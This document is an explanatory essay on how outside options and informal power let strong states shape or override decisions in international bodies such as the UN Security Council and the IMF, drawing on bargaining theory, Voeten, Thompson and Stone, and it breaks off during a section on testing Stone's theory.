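# Outside options and informal veto power in international organizations

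## Votes, vetoes and alternatives to membership

An international organization is a body that governments set up by treaty to make decisions together, such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization or the International Monetary Fund. The treaty sets who votes, how much each vote counts and how many votes a decision needs. These rules do not fully determine who gets their way. A government that could reach its goal without the organization often has more influence inside it than its votes would explain, because the other members want to keep it involved. Some members hold a formal veto, a written right to block a decision by voting against it. Others seem to have an informal veto, meaning they can stop or weaken a decision that the written rules would let the rest pass.

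### How international bodies decide

The oldest voting rule is unanimity, under which a single vote against defeats a proposal. Governments long took it for granted, since binding a state against its will seemed to violate its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth century were the first to relax it, because they found it impractical and dealt with narrow matters on which governments could accept being outvoted. Unanimity survives where the stakes are high. For example, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, still needs it to pass tax laws.

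Consensus resembles unanimity but involves no vote. A text passes if no member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization makes nearly all its decisions this way, although its treaty allows members to vote when consensus fails.

Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes with more than half the votes. The UN General Assembly decides ordinary questions this way, with one vote for each of its 193 members. Large states tolerate losing there partly because most of its resolutions are not binding. Qualified majority rules require a larger share. For most EU legislation, the Council needs the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

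Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually according to how much they pay in or how much they use the organization. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend mostly on each member's financial quota. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes. Changing the quotas takes 85 percent, so the US is the only country that can block a change on its own, although the Fund's treaty never uses the word "veto".

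A substantive resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

After the Second World War, roughly 45 percent of intergovernmental organizations used majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. These figures don't reflect that many organizations apply a stricter rule to money, security or changes to their own charter than to everyday business.

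### What a member can do instead

A state's outside option is what it can get, alone or with allies, without acting through the organization. It comes in three forms, which differ in what the state gives up.

A state can leave an international organization, as the United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, but it then loses its vote and the benefits of membership. A government makes an exit threat when it says it will leave unless something changes. A state can also act outside the organization while remaining a member. China kept its seat at the World Bank when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 and lends for similar purposes. Or a state can stay and not comply with its obligations. Hungary remained in the EU while keeping asylum rules that the EU's Court of Justice had found unlawful, and in June 2024 the court fined it €200 million.

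*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) gives a reason to doubt that a vote, a veto or an alternative to membership always benefits the state that has it. It models a union of governments, such as a federation with a common market. Each government gains when the others comply with the rules but would rather cheat a little itself. The members see only a noisy signal of cheating, and when the signal crosses a threshold they all retaliate by complying less for a while. Small breaches are hard to detect, so some cheating persists however harsh the retaliation.

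If members can also leave, a government will do so when retaliation would hurt more than exit, so no punishment can be worse than exit. Milder punishment deters less, compliance falls, and the union produces less for everyone, including the member with the exit option. In the model, an exit option raises its holder's welfare only when it is better than membership. A mediocre one makes the holder worse off, and Bednar advises governments in a union worth keeping to make exit as unattractive as they can. The argument applies better to bodies whose members enforce the rules by retaliating against each other, as in trade, than to a body that mainly spends a budget.

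Cooperation can change a state's alternatives. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, starts from the worry that the policy changes an agreement requires will weaken a state's outside options, and so its later bargaining power. He finds that uncertainty about this effect is an obstacle to deep agreements.

### Dividing 100

In a simple example, two governments, A and B, can produce 100 by working together and have to agree on how to divide it. A can get 30 elsewhere and B can get nothing. The disagreement outcome is what happens if bargaining fails, which here means that A has 30 and B has 0. In other cases it is the status quo, the policy that continues without an agreement.

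The bargaining range is the set of compromises that both sides prefer to the disagreement outcome. A's share can be anything from just over 30 to just under 100. If B could get 80 elsewhere, the two would need 110 between them to stay, which is more than the 100 available, so there would be no bargaining range and they would do better apart.

One common way to predict where in the range they will settle is to give A its 30 and split the gain from cooperation equally. Cooperation adds 70, so each side gets 35 of that, and the division is 65 to 35. This is the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, with the outside option as the disagreement point.

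Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this treatment naive. In their analysis, A and B divide the 100 equally, as they would if A did not have the alternative worth 30. A threat is credible if the party making it would prefer to carry it out when its demand is refused. If A threatens to leave unless it gets 65, B can ignore the threat, because A would be giup a deal worth 50 for one worth 30. If A could get 60 elsewhere, its threat to leave would be credible, and B would have to offer 60 but no more, so the division would be 60 to 40. Under this outside option principle, an alternative changes the bargain only if it is worth more than its holder would get by agreeing.

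| What A can get elsewhere | Division if the alternative is the disagreement point | Division under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| 30 | 65 to 35 | 50 to 50 |
| 60 | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 |

The principle follows from a model in which two sides take turns making offers and delay makes a deal worth less. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) sets out the general version. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100, and a deal one round later is worth 90 percent as much. The proposer has to offer the other side just enough that refusing and proposing next is no better. If the proposer keeps *x*, the other side gets 100 − *x*, which must equal 0.9*x*, so the proposer keeps about 52.6 and the other side gets 47.4. As the time between rounds shrinks, the split approaches 50 to 50. If either side can also leave after refusing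 an offer, an outside option worth 30 has no effect, because waiting one round for a deal worth 47.4 today is better.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton reported that this prediction performed well against the conventional method in their experiment. Later experiments give less support to theories of bargaining power in general. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of receiving them from the experimenter. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the amount being bargained over. Subjects still took less advantage of strong positions than theory predicts. Diplomats may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the result is a reason not to infer influence directly from a list of alternatives.

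An alternative's effect on bargaining power also depends on whether a party can enjoy it while the talks continue. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house. A seller who would get £60,000 from one buyer gains nothing from a rival's fixed offer of £59,000, because taking it ends the talks and leaves her with less money. But enjoying living in the house during the talks strengthens her bargaining position, because it makes her less eager to sell. Muthoo calls this an inside option.

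Leaving an organization is like selling to the rival buyer. Acting elsewhere while still a member, or staying and not complying, looks more like living in the house, since the state collects the benefit while bargaining continues. If A's 30 were a benefit of this kind, the division would move to 65 to 35 after all. So a state that can quietly carry on by itself may gain from a modest alternative, while a state that can only withdraw would need an alternative better than the deal on offer.

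### Where the principle fails

The principle has exceptions, and two of them bear on governments. The first concerns outside options that need partners. A state that wants to act without an organization must usually negotiate with allies, so the value of its outside option depends on how those talks go. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, the principle predicts that the higher-value buyer will get it for 60. This holds if the players disregard the history of failed talks. If their behavior can depend on that history, any price from 50 to 100 is possible as the players become very patient. The price can fall below 60 when everyone expects the seller to return to whichever buyer has just turned her down, because then the buyers barely compete.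 It can rise above 60 when the higher-value buyer fears that a refusal will send the seller into a long and fruitless negotiation with the other buyer.

The other exception arises when the remaining party would do well after a walkout. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* examines bargaining in which only one side can leave. Suppose that A's departure would give A 10 and B 90. An equal split is still possible, but so is 10 for A and 90 for B. If both expect A to leave as soon as an offer fails, B can refuse anything less than 90, and A has no reason to keep bargaining because it expects 10 either way. A's ability to leave has then made A worse off.

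The theory so far concerns two parties who must both agree, but under majority rule some members of an organization can settle matters without the rest. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia 2017) extends the theory to assemblies that divide resources by majority vote. In the standard model of such an assembly, the first proposer wins the support of a bare majority by offering them shares and leaves everyone else with nothing. Outside options have a different effect there, which is easiest to see through an older idea about membership.

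### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). The two can conflict, because those who leave are no longer there to complain. But Hirschman also wrote that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit." He thought that loyalty holds people back from leaving and so gives them more reason to speak up.

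Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, modeled this as a game between an organization's leaders and its members. When the members have organized to bargain, the two sides split the gains from staying together. Gehlbach uses the exit payoffs as the disagreement point, a step Binmore, Shaked and Sutton objected to, so in his model every improvement in the members' alternatives helps them. The members' share also falls as the leaders' payoff after a walkout rises. On the scale of 100, members with an alternative of 30 get 65 if their departure leaves the leaders with nothing, and 55 if it leaves the leaders with 20.

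When the members have not organized, the leaders make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the members get only what they could get by leaving. Being outvoted is most like this case. Suppose B is a majority that can set the division as it likes, so that A may get nothing under the written rules. If the joint work needs A, however, and A can get 30 elsewhere, B has to leave A at least 30. That alternative did not help A in a bargain between equals, but it does here because A's votes cannot secure any share. If the work does not need A, B can let A leave.

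In Gehlbach's model, no member ever leaves, because the leaders know what members could get elsewhere and concede just enough to keep them. This result depends on everyone being fully informed, but it makes real organizations hard to interpret, since the possibility of withdrawal may shape every decision even in an organization that no state has left.

### Four views of the informal veto

When does a state with a good alternative to membership have more influence than its votes give it, and is that extra influence enough to stop something a majority has decided? The second question is harder. Getting something done despite other states' objections is different from defeating a limit that most members want. The difference would matter in an AI consortium, a proposed body through which several states would jointly develop the most advanced AI, if most members voted to pause and the member with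 the most computing power did not want to.

Scholars have explained the relationship between formal voting rules and the power of strong states in four ways. In the political scientist Erik Voeten's model of the Security Council, a state able to act alone can extract concessions even from members with a formal veto, because they would rather influence its action than have no say in it. Randall Stone, also a political scientist, argues that weaker members let the strongest state override the ordinary procedures when it cares enough, because the organization is worth much less to them without its participation. A third view is that voting rules do bind strong states, but only when governments have chosen rules whose results the losers will obey. The fourth emphasizes norms, holding that members who decide by consensus refrain from using their power because they share expectations about how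 decisions should be made.

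## The view that acting outside beats a veto

In the 1990s the Security Council approved far more military and peacekeeping missions than it had during the Cold War, including some that Russia and China disliked. Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) explains this without assuming that the great powers had begun to agree with each other. After the Soviet collapse, the United States could intervene abroad without risking a war with another superpower. Russia and China could still veto a resolution, but a veto no longer prevented the intervention. They could have some say in what the US did by negotiating a resolution instead.

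### A line with three states on it

In Voeten's model, policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. A superpower prefers the policy at 0, a challenger prefers the policy at 1, and an ally prefers one in between. In the Security Council these are roughly the United States, Russia or China, and Britain or France. The line could represent the Council's response to a government that has attacked its neighbor, from full-scale intervention at 0 to no response at 1. Each state's loss is the distance between the actual policy and the one it prefers. Any of the three can veto a resolution.

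Suppose the ally is at 0.4 and the status quo is 0.7. If change can only come through the Council, policy stays at 0.7. The superpower and the ally want a lower policy, but the challenger vetoes it, and they veto the higher policy the challenger wants.

Now suppose the superpower can also act alone and impose 0. Other governments would resent this and cooperate less afterwards. Call the resulting political loss *cA* for bypassing the ally and *cC* for bypassing the challenger. The superpower loses 0.7 if it accepts the status quo and *cA* + *cC* if it acts alone, so its threat to act alone is credible when *cA* + *cC* is less than the status quo. If *cA* is 0.1 and *cC* is 0.2, it loses 0.3 by acting alone, and the threat is credible.

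This creates a bargaining range from 0 to 0.3. The superpower would rather accept any policy in that range than lose 0.3 to get its way, and both the ally and the challenger prefer all of these policies to 0. In Voeten's model, they settle on 0.3.

| Outcome | Superpower's loss | Ally's loss | Challenger's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0.7) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Superpower acts alone (0) | 0.3, all of it political cost | 0.4 | 1.0 |
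| Council deal (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The challenger ends up worse off than under the status quo, but it votes for the deal or abstains because unilateral action would be even worse for it. The ally also has reason to fear unilateral action, because it wants change but would rather keep the status quo than see the superpower go all the way to 0.

The two sides settle on 0.3, the worst policy the superpower will accept, because delay favors the challenger. While they talk, the policy stays at 0.7, which the challenger prefers to anything on offer. The challenger is like Muthoo's seller, who still enjoys living in her house while she bargains over the price. The superpower loses 0.7 for as long as the talks last. The challenger can therefore reject any demand for a policy below 0.3, and it concedes only enough to keep the superpower from walking out and acting outside the organization.

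So the outside option makes a deal possible, but the superpower does no better under that deal than it would by acting alone. It loses 0.3 either way, and the others get all of the benefit from avoiding unilateral action. Any increase in the political costs of acting alone moves the deal the same distance away from the superpower's preferred outcome. If those costs were 0.5, the deal would be at 0.5, so a superpower that cares more about the Council's approval gets less from the Council. If they were above 0.7, the threat to act alone would no longer be credible and the challenger's veto would hold.

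The superpower might instead act with the ally and bypass only the challenger, as NATO later did in Kosovo. By the same reasoning, this doesn't help the superpower much. It avoids the 0.1 loss from bypassing the ally, but the ally can ask for a policy of 0.1 in return for joining, which brings the superpower's loss back to 0.3.

In Voeten's model, a superpower can get past other states' vetoes on an action it can take alone, because the challenger's veto stops only the resolution, which the superpower doesn't need. The superpower always wants change, and the states with vetoes defend the status quo. Voeten does not model a majority that wants to stop the superpower from doing something. In the actual Council, the US would use its formal veto against a resolution limiting its actions, so we can't learn from the Council whether a strong state without a veto could block one.

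### When the threat may be a bluff

So far the challenger has known what acting alone would cost the superpower. Voeten also considers a challenger that does not know whether this cost is low enough that the superpower would act, or so high that it would rather live with the status quo, which makes its threat empty. Call the low cost *cL*, and suppose it is 0.2, as before. A superpower with this cost will accept nothing above 0.3.

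If the challenger accepts 0.3, it gets that policy for certain. If it refuses, the policy stays at 0.7 when the threat is empty and falls to 0 when the threat is real. Let *p* be the probability, in the challenger's view, that the threat is empty. The expected policy from refusing is then 0.7*p*. The challenger wants the policy to be as high as possible, so it refuses when 0.7*p* is more than 0.3, or when *p* is above about 0.43. In general, agreement fails when *p* exceeds (*cA* + *cL*) / status quo.

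Uncertainty about whether a threat is a bluff can lead to outside action that leaves all three states worse off than a deal would have. Suppose the challenger thinks there is an even chance of a bluff, but the threat is real. The challenger refuses, and the superpower acts alone and loses 0.3. With a deal at 0.25, the superpower would have lost 0.25 instead of 0.3, the ally 0.15 instead of 0.4, and the challenger 0.75 instead of 1. If the challenger instead puts the chance of a bluff at 40 percent, it accepts a deal at 0.3, and a superpower that was bluffing gets a concession it could not have taken by force.

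A superpower with a better outside option demands more, so the challenger is more willing to gamble that the superpower is bluffing. If *cL* were 0.05, the superpower would insist on 0.15 or less, and the challenger would refuse if it saw more than a 21 percent chance of a bluff. The superpower can't prove that it is serious by saying so, because a bluffing government would say the same. That is one reason governments make public commitments that are embarrassing to abandon, or offer side payments to make acceptance easier.

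### The Council after 1990

The Council did become much more active. According to Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), a political science blog post about Voeten's article, the Council approved 15 peacekeeping operations from 1945 to 1989 and 31 from 1990 to 1998. Over the same periods, it passed 22 and then 145 resolutions under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that lets it impose sanctions or authorize force.

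Vetoes became rarer in the 1990s. The permanent members vetoed only ten drafts that decade, the fewest in any decade, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work. Voeten reports 279 vetoes before 1990.

Greater harmony among the great powers could also explain this. Voeten replies that China often abstained on resolutions about the use of force, and Russia sometimes did, letting through measures they would not support. Voeten also notes that the US was nearly always on the winning side in the Council, while the General Assembly frequently outvoted it. In 1998, for example, the Assembly called for an end to the US embargo on Cuba by 157 votes to 2. If other governments had come to share American views, the US should have done well in both places. The difference is easier to explain if the US had a credible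 threat on questions before the Council but not on those before the Assembly.

I find this comparison more persuasive than the fall in vetoes.

 

The table *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) implies 232 vetoes before 1990. Voeten's figure of 279 is probably higher because older counts included closed ballots on candidates for Secretary-General. The US, Britain and France cast 115 of the 232, many of them to protect Israel or to prevent sanctions on white-minority governments in southern Africa. So about half of the Cold War vetoes were not cases of a challenger blocking the US. The Soviet Union had also stopped using its veto before the US gained its freedom of action, casting none from March 1984 until it dissolved in 1991. The People's Republic of China cast two vetoes in 1972 and then none until 1997.

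### The Gulf War, Haiti and Kosovo

In the Gulf War, one of Voeten's cases, states with vetoes got changes to the Council's resolutions in return for their consent. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US supplied most of the forces that drove it out. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher urged President George H. W. Bush not to return to the Council for permission to attack, because "we risk amendments." Bush went back anyway. The political scientist Alexander Thompson describes the resulting amendments in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006). When the Council authorized navies to enforce the embargo on Iraq, China, France and the Soviet Union replaced the loose American wording on force with stricter language, and the Soviets delayed the resolution for at least ten days. Later the Soviets asked that Iraq have until 31 January 1991 to withdraw, the US wanted an earlier date, and the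 Council settled on a French compromise of 15 January. China abstained on the final resolution.

This looks like the model's bargain, in which others give up their veto for some influence over the timing and scope of an intervention. But the US threat to act alone may have been weaker than one would expect from its military strength. Thompson reports that by November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. In the model's terms, the United States would have lost a lot by bypassing the allies.

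Haiti fits the model more easily. A military coup had removed its elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, and by mid-1994 the US was openly preparing to invade. On 31 July the Council authorized force by 12 votes to none, with Brazil and China abstaining. Russia voted in favor. Ten days earlier the Council had given Russia something it wanted by welcoming the presence of Russian-led peacekeepers in Georgia. That exchange involves a second issue, which the model cannot represent because it has only one dimension.

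Kosovo is the case in which agreement failed. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanian population, without the Council's authorization, which Russia and China would have vetoed. Russia had some reason to doubt that NATO would carry out its threat, because NATO needed the agreement of all 19 members and had called off threatened air strikes in October 1998 after Yugoslavia made concessions. The result under uncertainty could therefore explain the breakdown. But the Russian government may instead have known that the bombing would come and preferred open opposition to sharing responsibility for it. The outcome alone does not show which explanation is right.

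Two days after the bombing began, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop. The Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3. So Kosovo is an example of a strong state getting past two vetoes without defying the Council's majority. In June, after Yugoslavia had given in, Russia voted for the resolution that put Kosovo under UN administration, and China abstained.

### Syria in 2013

Syria's civil war tested the theory twelve years after Voeten published it. Russia and China had vetoed three draft resolutions on Syria by the summer of 2013. In August a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. On 14 September the US and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Good Authority wrote that day, before the Council had voted, that this pattern had "basically happened before". Two weeks later the Council adopted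 the plan unanimously. Russia had changed its position after the US threat, while the war and the Syrian government remained the same.

The threat was not very convincing, however. The British parliament had voted against taking part, and Congress seemed likely to refuse the authorization Obama had requested. The model can still explain Russia's agreement if the US was asking for little. With the worst deal acceptable to the US at 0.6 instead of 0.3, Russia would have refused only if it thought the chance of a bluff was above 86 percent. This is only a possible reading, because nobody knows how likely Russia thought a bluff was.

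Air strikes could not have removed Syria's stockpile, but the agreement removed most of it. This is a harder problem for the model because the US got something through the Council that it could not have obtained alone, whereas the superpower in Voeten's model never does better than its outside option.

The effect did not last. Russia resumed vetoing drafts on Syria in 2014, and the US struck Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 without the Council's approval.

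### The return of the veto

Vetoes have since become more common than during the Cold War, not counting vetoes of UN membership applications, which no state could have bypassed. The yearly rates below are calculated from the counts in Security Council Report and the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present*.

| Period | Vetoes | Vetoes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989, without membership applications | 173 | 3.9 |
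| 1990–2014 | 36 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2024 | 47 | 4.7 |

Voeten's model gives one reason to expect this. The veto holds when the drawbacks of acting alone are too great, and intervening in Ukraine, or in Syria after Russian forces arrived in 2015, risked a clash between nuclear powers. The older pattern has also continued. In 2025 the Council adopted US-backed resolutions on Gaza and Haiti, with Russia and China abstaining on both. Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* lists these resolutions among the year's notable decisions.

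The war with Iran, which American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, is harder to reconcile with this view. The US had shown that it would act without the Council. Yet on 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft from Bahrain and other Arab states that encouraged countries to coordinate defensive escorts for ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Eleven members voted for it. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), China's ambassador said that adopting it while the US was threatening Iran would send "an extremely wrong message". The two challengers apparently cared more about withholding approval than about shaping what the escorts did. In the model a challenger cares only about the resulting policy, so it has no reason to give anything up for a gesture of this kind.

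A veto is also more effective when the superpower wants something that only the Council can provide. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a US draft to extend the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran, again with 11 votes in favor, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The US can collect its own intelligence, but it can't give its findings the standing of an independent UN panel. The US representative complained that the Council was losing its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Britain said the sanctions were still in force, which Russia and China deny.

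The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when nothing passes. In October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft that would have endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and closed the UN's peacekeeping mission there by the end of April 2027. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three votes, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mission's mandate was due to expire the next day. A small UN team began winding down the mission on 1 November, according to local reports cited in The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. Russia kept the Council from endorsing Morocco's claim, but its veto could not keep the mission going, because an extension needed nine votes. In Voeten's example the status quo continues until someone changes it, but here the mandate lapsed on its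 own, sooner than the US draft would have closed the mission.

### Going to the Council to send information

Thompson has a different explanation of why powerful states go to the Council at all. In Voeten's model, the superpower would prefer to have no limits but accepts them because other states demand them. In Thompson's account, the superpower benefits from accepting limits, because doing so gives other governments and their citizens information that its own statements could not.

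Foreign leaders want to know the superpower's intentions. A government planning to dominate a region would not want to lose its freedom of action, spend months bargaining, delay its attack and then submit to scrutiny. A government that accepts all this therefore gives credible evidence that its aims are limited. Foreign citizens know little about the crisis and have no reason to study it, so they need a shortcut for judging whether the intervention serves anyone besides the state leading it. Approval from a body with varied interests provides one. Thompson draws on research on the US Congress, which finds that committees with diverse members give the full chamber more credible information than committees of like-minded ones. A coalition of the superpower's friends would have approved almost anything, so its approval reveals little.

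His evidence comes from the Gulf War. Arab governments feared that the US wanted permanent bases or control of the region, and the Soviet and French governments worried about their own influence there. The limits in the resolutions helped calm these fears. Bush later said that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the Council had approved, although he had other reasons not to march on Baghdad. Leaders also used the UN's approval at home. A joint statement by Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned the UN or the Council seven times in sixteen sentences. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and others contributed $54 billion to the US.

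Thompson's account helps explain why US Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November 1990 collecting votes, which is puzzling if, as in Voeten's account, a Council deal leaves the superpower no better off than acting alone. The support that followed is a good reason for doing so. Thompson also explains where *cA* and *cC* come from, which are largely the support a state loses when it cannot reassure others. The two theories are compatible to that extent, and much of the Gulf War evidence fits both. The Soviets and the French could have extracted the delays and the stricter wording as concessions, and these changes could also have reassured Arab governments.

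Voeten and Thompson differ over which votes matter. For Voeten, they are the votes of the states that can veto. If the Council's value lies in the information it provides, as Thompson argues, a veto by a state that everyone expected to object should do less damage than a failure to win over the uncommitted members. Iraq in 2003 is consistent with this. The US and Britain gave up on a resolution authorizing the invasion when France was threatening a veto and they also lacked the nine votes needed to pass it. Most of the support they had hoped for, before and after the invasion, did not come. Over Kosovo, they had the backing of NATO, which is much less neutral than the Council. Germany and Canada joined the bombing, although Thompson lists them among the countries that will not intervene without an international organization's mandate. So approval from like-minded states may be worth more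 than his theory implies, at least to those states.

Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days, and it invites the state that cast the veto to speak first. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto. In Voeten's model these debates would change nothing, because the challenger loses nothing by vetoing. If information and reputation matter as much as Thompson thinks, the debates should discourage some vetoes. The permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. According to the UN's summary, vetoes fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2021, but China and Russia then vetoed the drafts on Hormuz and the Iran panel, and Russia vetoed the one on Western Sahara.

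## The view that informal control is the price of participation

At the International Monetary Fund, members almost never vote against each other. Yet the United States, with about a sixth of the votes, has repeatedly changed the terms on which the Fund lends. Voeten's model doesn't explain this well, because no other member is trying to veto anything. Stone asks how a state can control an organization in which it holds far less than a majority of the votes, and why the other members accept this.

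Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, defines informal governance as unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially change or replace what a treaty provides. Many organizations never vote, or vote almost unanimously, so he thinks theories about how majorities form can explain little about who has influence in them.

### Structural, formal and informal power

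Structural power means having attractive outside options whose use would harm other states. A small contributor to the IMF has no structural power there, even if it would lose nothing by leaving, because the Fund would carry on much as before. The United States could do real damage by leaving. Stone thinks a state uses structural power best when it never has to exercise it openly.

Formal power is the rights a treaty assigns, such as votes, vetoes and committee seats. It determines what an organization does in ordinary times. Informal power is the ability to get a result by going around the normal procedures, though doing so has drawbacks. For example, a government might lobby the organization's head or settle the agenda before a meeting. Strong states are better at this because they have more information and easier access to the right people. Other states tend to give way to them when they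 have no important interests of their own at stake.

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone gives an example from the G-7, a group of seven rich countries whose private talks guided the IMF and world trade negotiations for decades. Membership was valuable mainly because it meant meeting with the United States. During George W. Bush's second term, the US government chose to deal with the larger G-20 instead, and the other six members could not resist the change. Stone also takes this shift as a sign of American decline, since the G-20's members have more varied interests and are harder to lead.

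### An exchange between strong and weak

Stone's argument starts from the problem that a government with good alternatives to an organization can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would hurt it badly, because everyone knows it would rather act elsewhere. The other members therefore gain little by writing such a rule. Weak states don't have this problem because their alternatives are poor, so breaking the organization's rules would leave them worse off than obeying.

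Stone suggests that strong and weak states make an exchange over time. In ordinary times, weaker members have more formal control than their size justifies. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output but has only a sixth of the votes at the IMF. When an issue affects the strong state's core interests, the others let it take temporary control. Members rarely agree to this explicitly, and they don't have to write it into a treaty, because powerful states find ways to influence an organization unless something prevents them.

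The book models this argument as a game. A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why both sides might accept the exchange. Suppose an organization makes ten decisions a year, each worth 10 to the strong state and 10 to the weaker members, except that on one of the ten the strong state would lose 150 by following the normal procedure. If it followed the procedure all year, it would end up with 90 − 150 = −60, so it would rather leave and get 0. If it can override the procedure on that decision, it gains the usual 10, loses 30 in goodwill, ends up with 90 + 10 − 30 = 70, and stays.

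When the strong state overrides the weaker members on that decision, they lose 20 instead of gaining 10. They still gain 90 from the other nine decisions, which leaves them with 90 − 20 = 70. They accept this because, without the strong state, each decision would be worth only 4 to them, or 40 in all. Two overrides would leave them with 40, no better off than on their own. Three would leave them with 10, and they would prefer to carry on without the strong state.

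The strong state's structural power is reflected in the weaker members getting only 4 from each decision without it. If they could get 8, they would have 80 on their own and would not accept even one override. This matches Stone's conclusion that as American structural power declines, the US must use more restraint to keep an organization legitimate, and formal rules come to matter more.

The loss of 30 from overriding the others also matters. Without it, the strong state would override them over every small disagreement. If the loss were more than 100, the strong state would leave. Stone thinks organizations settle on procedures that make interference embarrassing enough to keep it from becoming routine, but not so embarrassing that the leading state loses interest.

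*A theory of international organization* (2011), the second chapter of Stone's book, defines legitimacy narrowly, in terms of voluntary participation. An organization can therefore be legitimate even if weak states resent it, so long as they prefer to belong.

### Where interference is easiest

Stone expects more informality where power is more concentrated and where the leading state's interests change less predictably. The European Union, for example, governs security policy more informally than trade. He argues that as power spreads and more states can manipulate an organization, deep cooperation requires more open and law-bound procedures. He points to the EU, where integration stalled for years until the leading states accepted the formal commitments of the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1991.

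How easily a strong state can influence a decision also depends on who makes it. Officials with discretion are the easiest to influence, because they can change a policy without explaining why. Judges are the hardest, because they must justify rulings by legal reasoning and a party that tries to influence them looks illegitimate. Legislative bodies fall in between, because states debate there in the open but a strong state can still influence what reaches the agenda. The IMF, whose management has wide discretion, should therefore be more open to interference than the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

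Stone (2011), in *Conclusions*, writes that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect the weak. Trade fits the second half of this claim poorly. Developing countries strongly resisted the WTO's court-like procedure because they expected to lose there, and Stone thinks they were right. The US and the EU had used their informal power to shape the new trade rules in their favor, so weak states would gain little even if the judges applying those rules were hard to pressure.

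Weaker states also respond to the danger of interference by delegating less. Where their interests persistently conflict with those of stronger members, as in trade, they avoid giving officials broad powers that a rival might capture. Where members share long-term aims, as the IMF's main shareholders do on financial stability and open markets, they delegate more. So the theory fits best when members agree about an organization's purpose but disagree about when to make exceptions.

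### How the United States influences IMF loans

The IMF attaches conditions to most of its loans, such as a ceiling on public debt or the sale of state-owned companies. Its managing director proposes each loan to the Executive Board, which represents the member states. Fund staff have already negotiated the terms with the borrower, so the board cannot amend them, and its votes are almost always unanimous. A state that wants different terms therefore has to act before the proposal reaches the board.

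*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) describes how the US exercises informal control. Most directors take no part in the negotiations and never see the confidential papers that set out how far the Fund's negotiators can go. Stone argues that these rules, which seem to protect the staff's independence, favor the US because it has other ways to get the information. The US director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before they left and after they returned. Senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the loans to Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The Fund's headquarters is also in Washington.

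Stone compares the US to a minority shareholder who controls a company by making more effort than the others. The smaller shareholders leave the work to the US because their interests rarely conflict with its own. France and Britain had similar influence over loans to some of their former colonies in Africa. The US rebuffed Japan when it tried to intervene in the programs for Indonesia and South Korea.

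This informal control is separate from the US veto. The Fund approves loans by a majority of the votes cast, so the US cannot approve or block one alone. The veto applies only to quota changes, treaty amendments and other major decisions that need 85 percent of the votes. The US share of the votes was 17 percent when Stone wrote his article and is about 16.5 percent now.

The formal veto has also had large effects. In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double quotas and shift votes toward emerging economies. Most members accepted the change, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. The United States could delay for years a change that most other members wanted because it had a written right to do so. Members had tripled the Fund's resources in 2009 through additional credit lines, without changing quotas.

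### Testing the theory on loan conditions

Stone reasoned that if the US takes control only in exceptional cases, its influence should reduce conditions, because the US steps in as a favor to a friendly government. It should help only countries that matter to American foreign policy, and only when they urgently need the money, because a government that can manage without help will save its influence in Washington for later.

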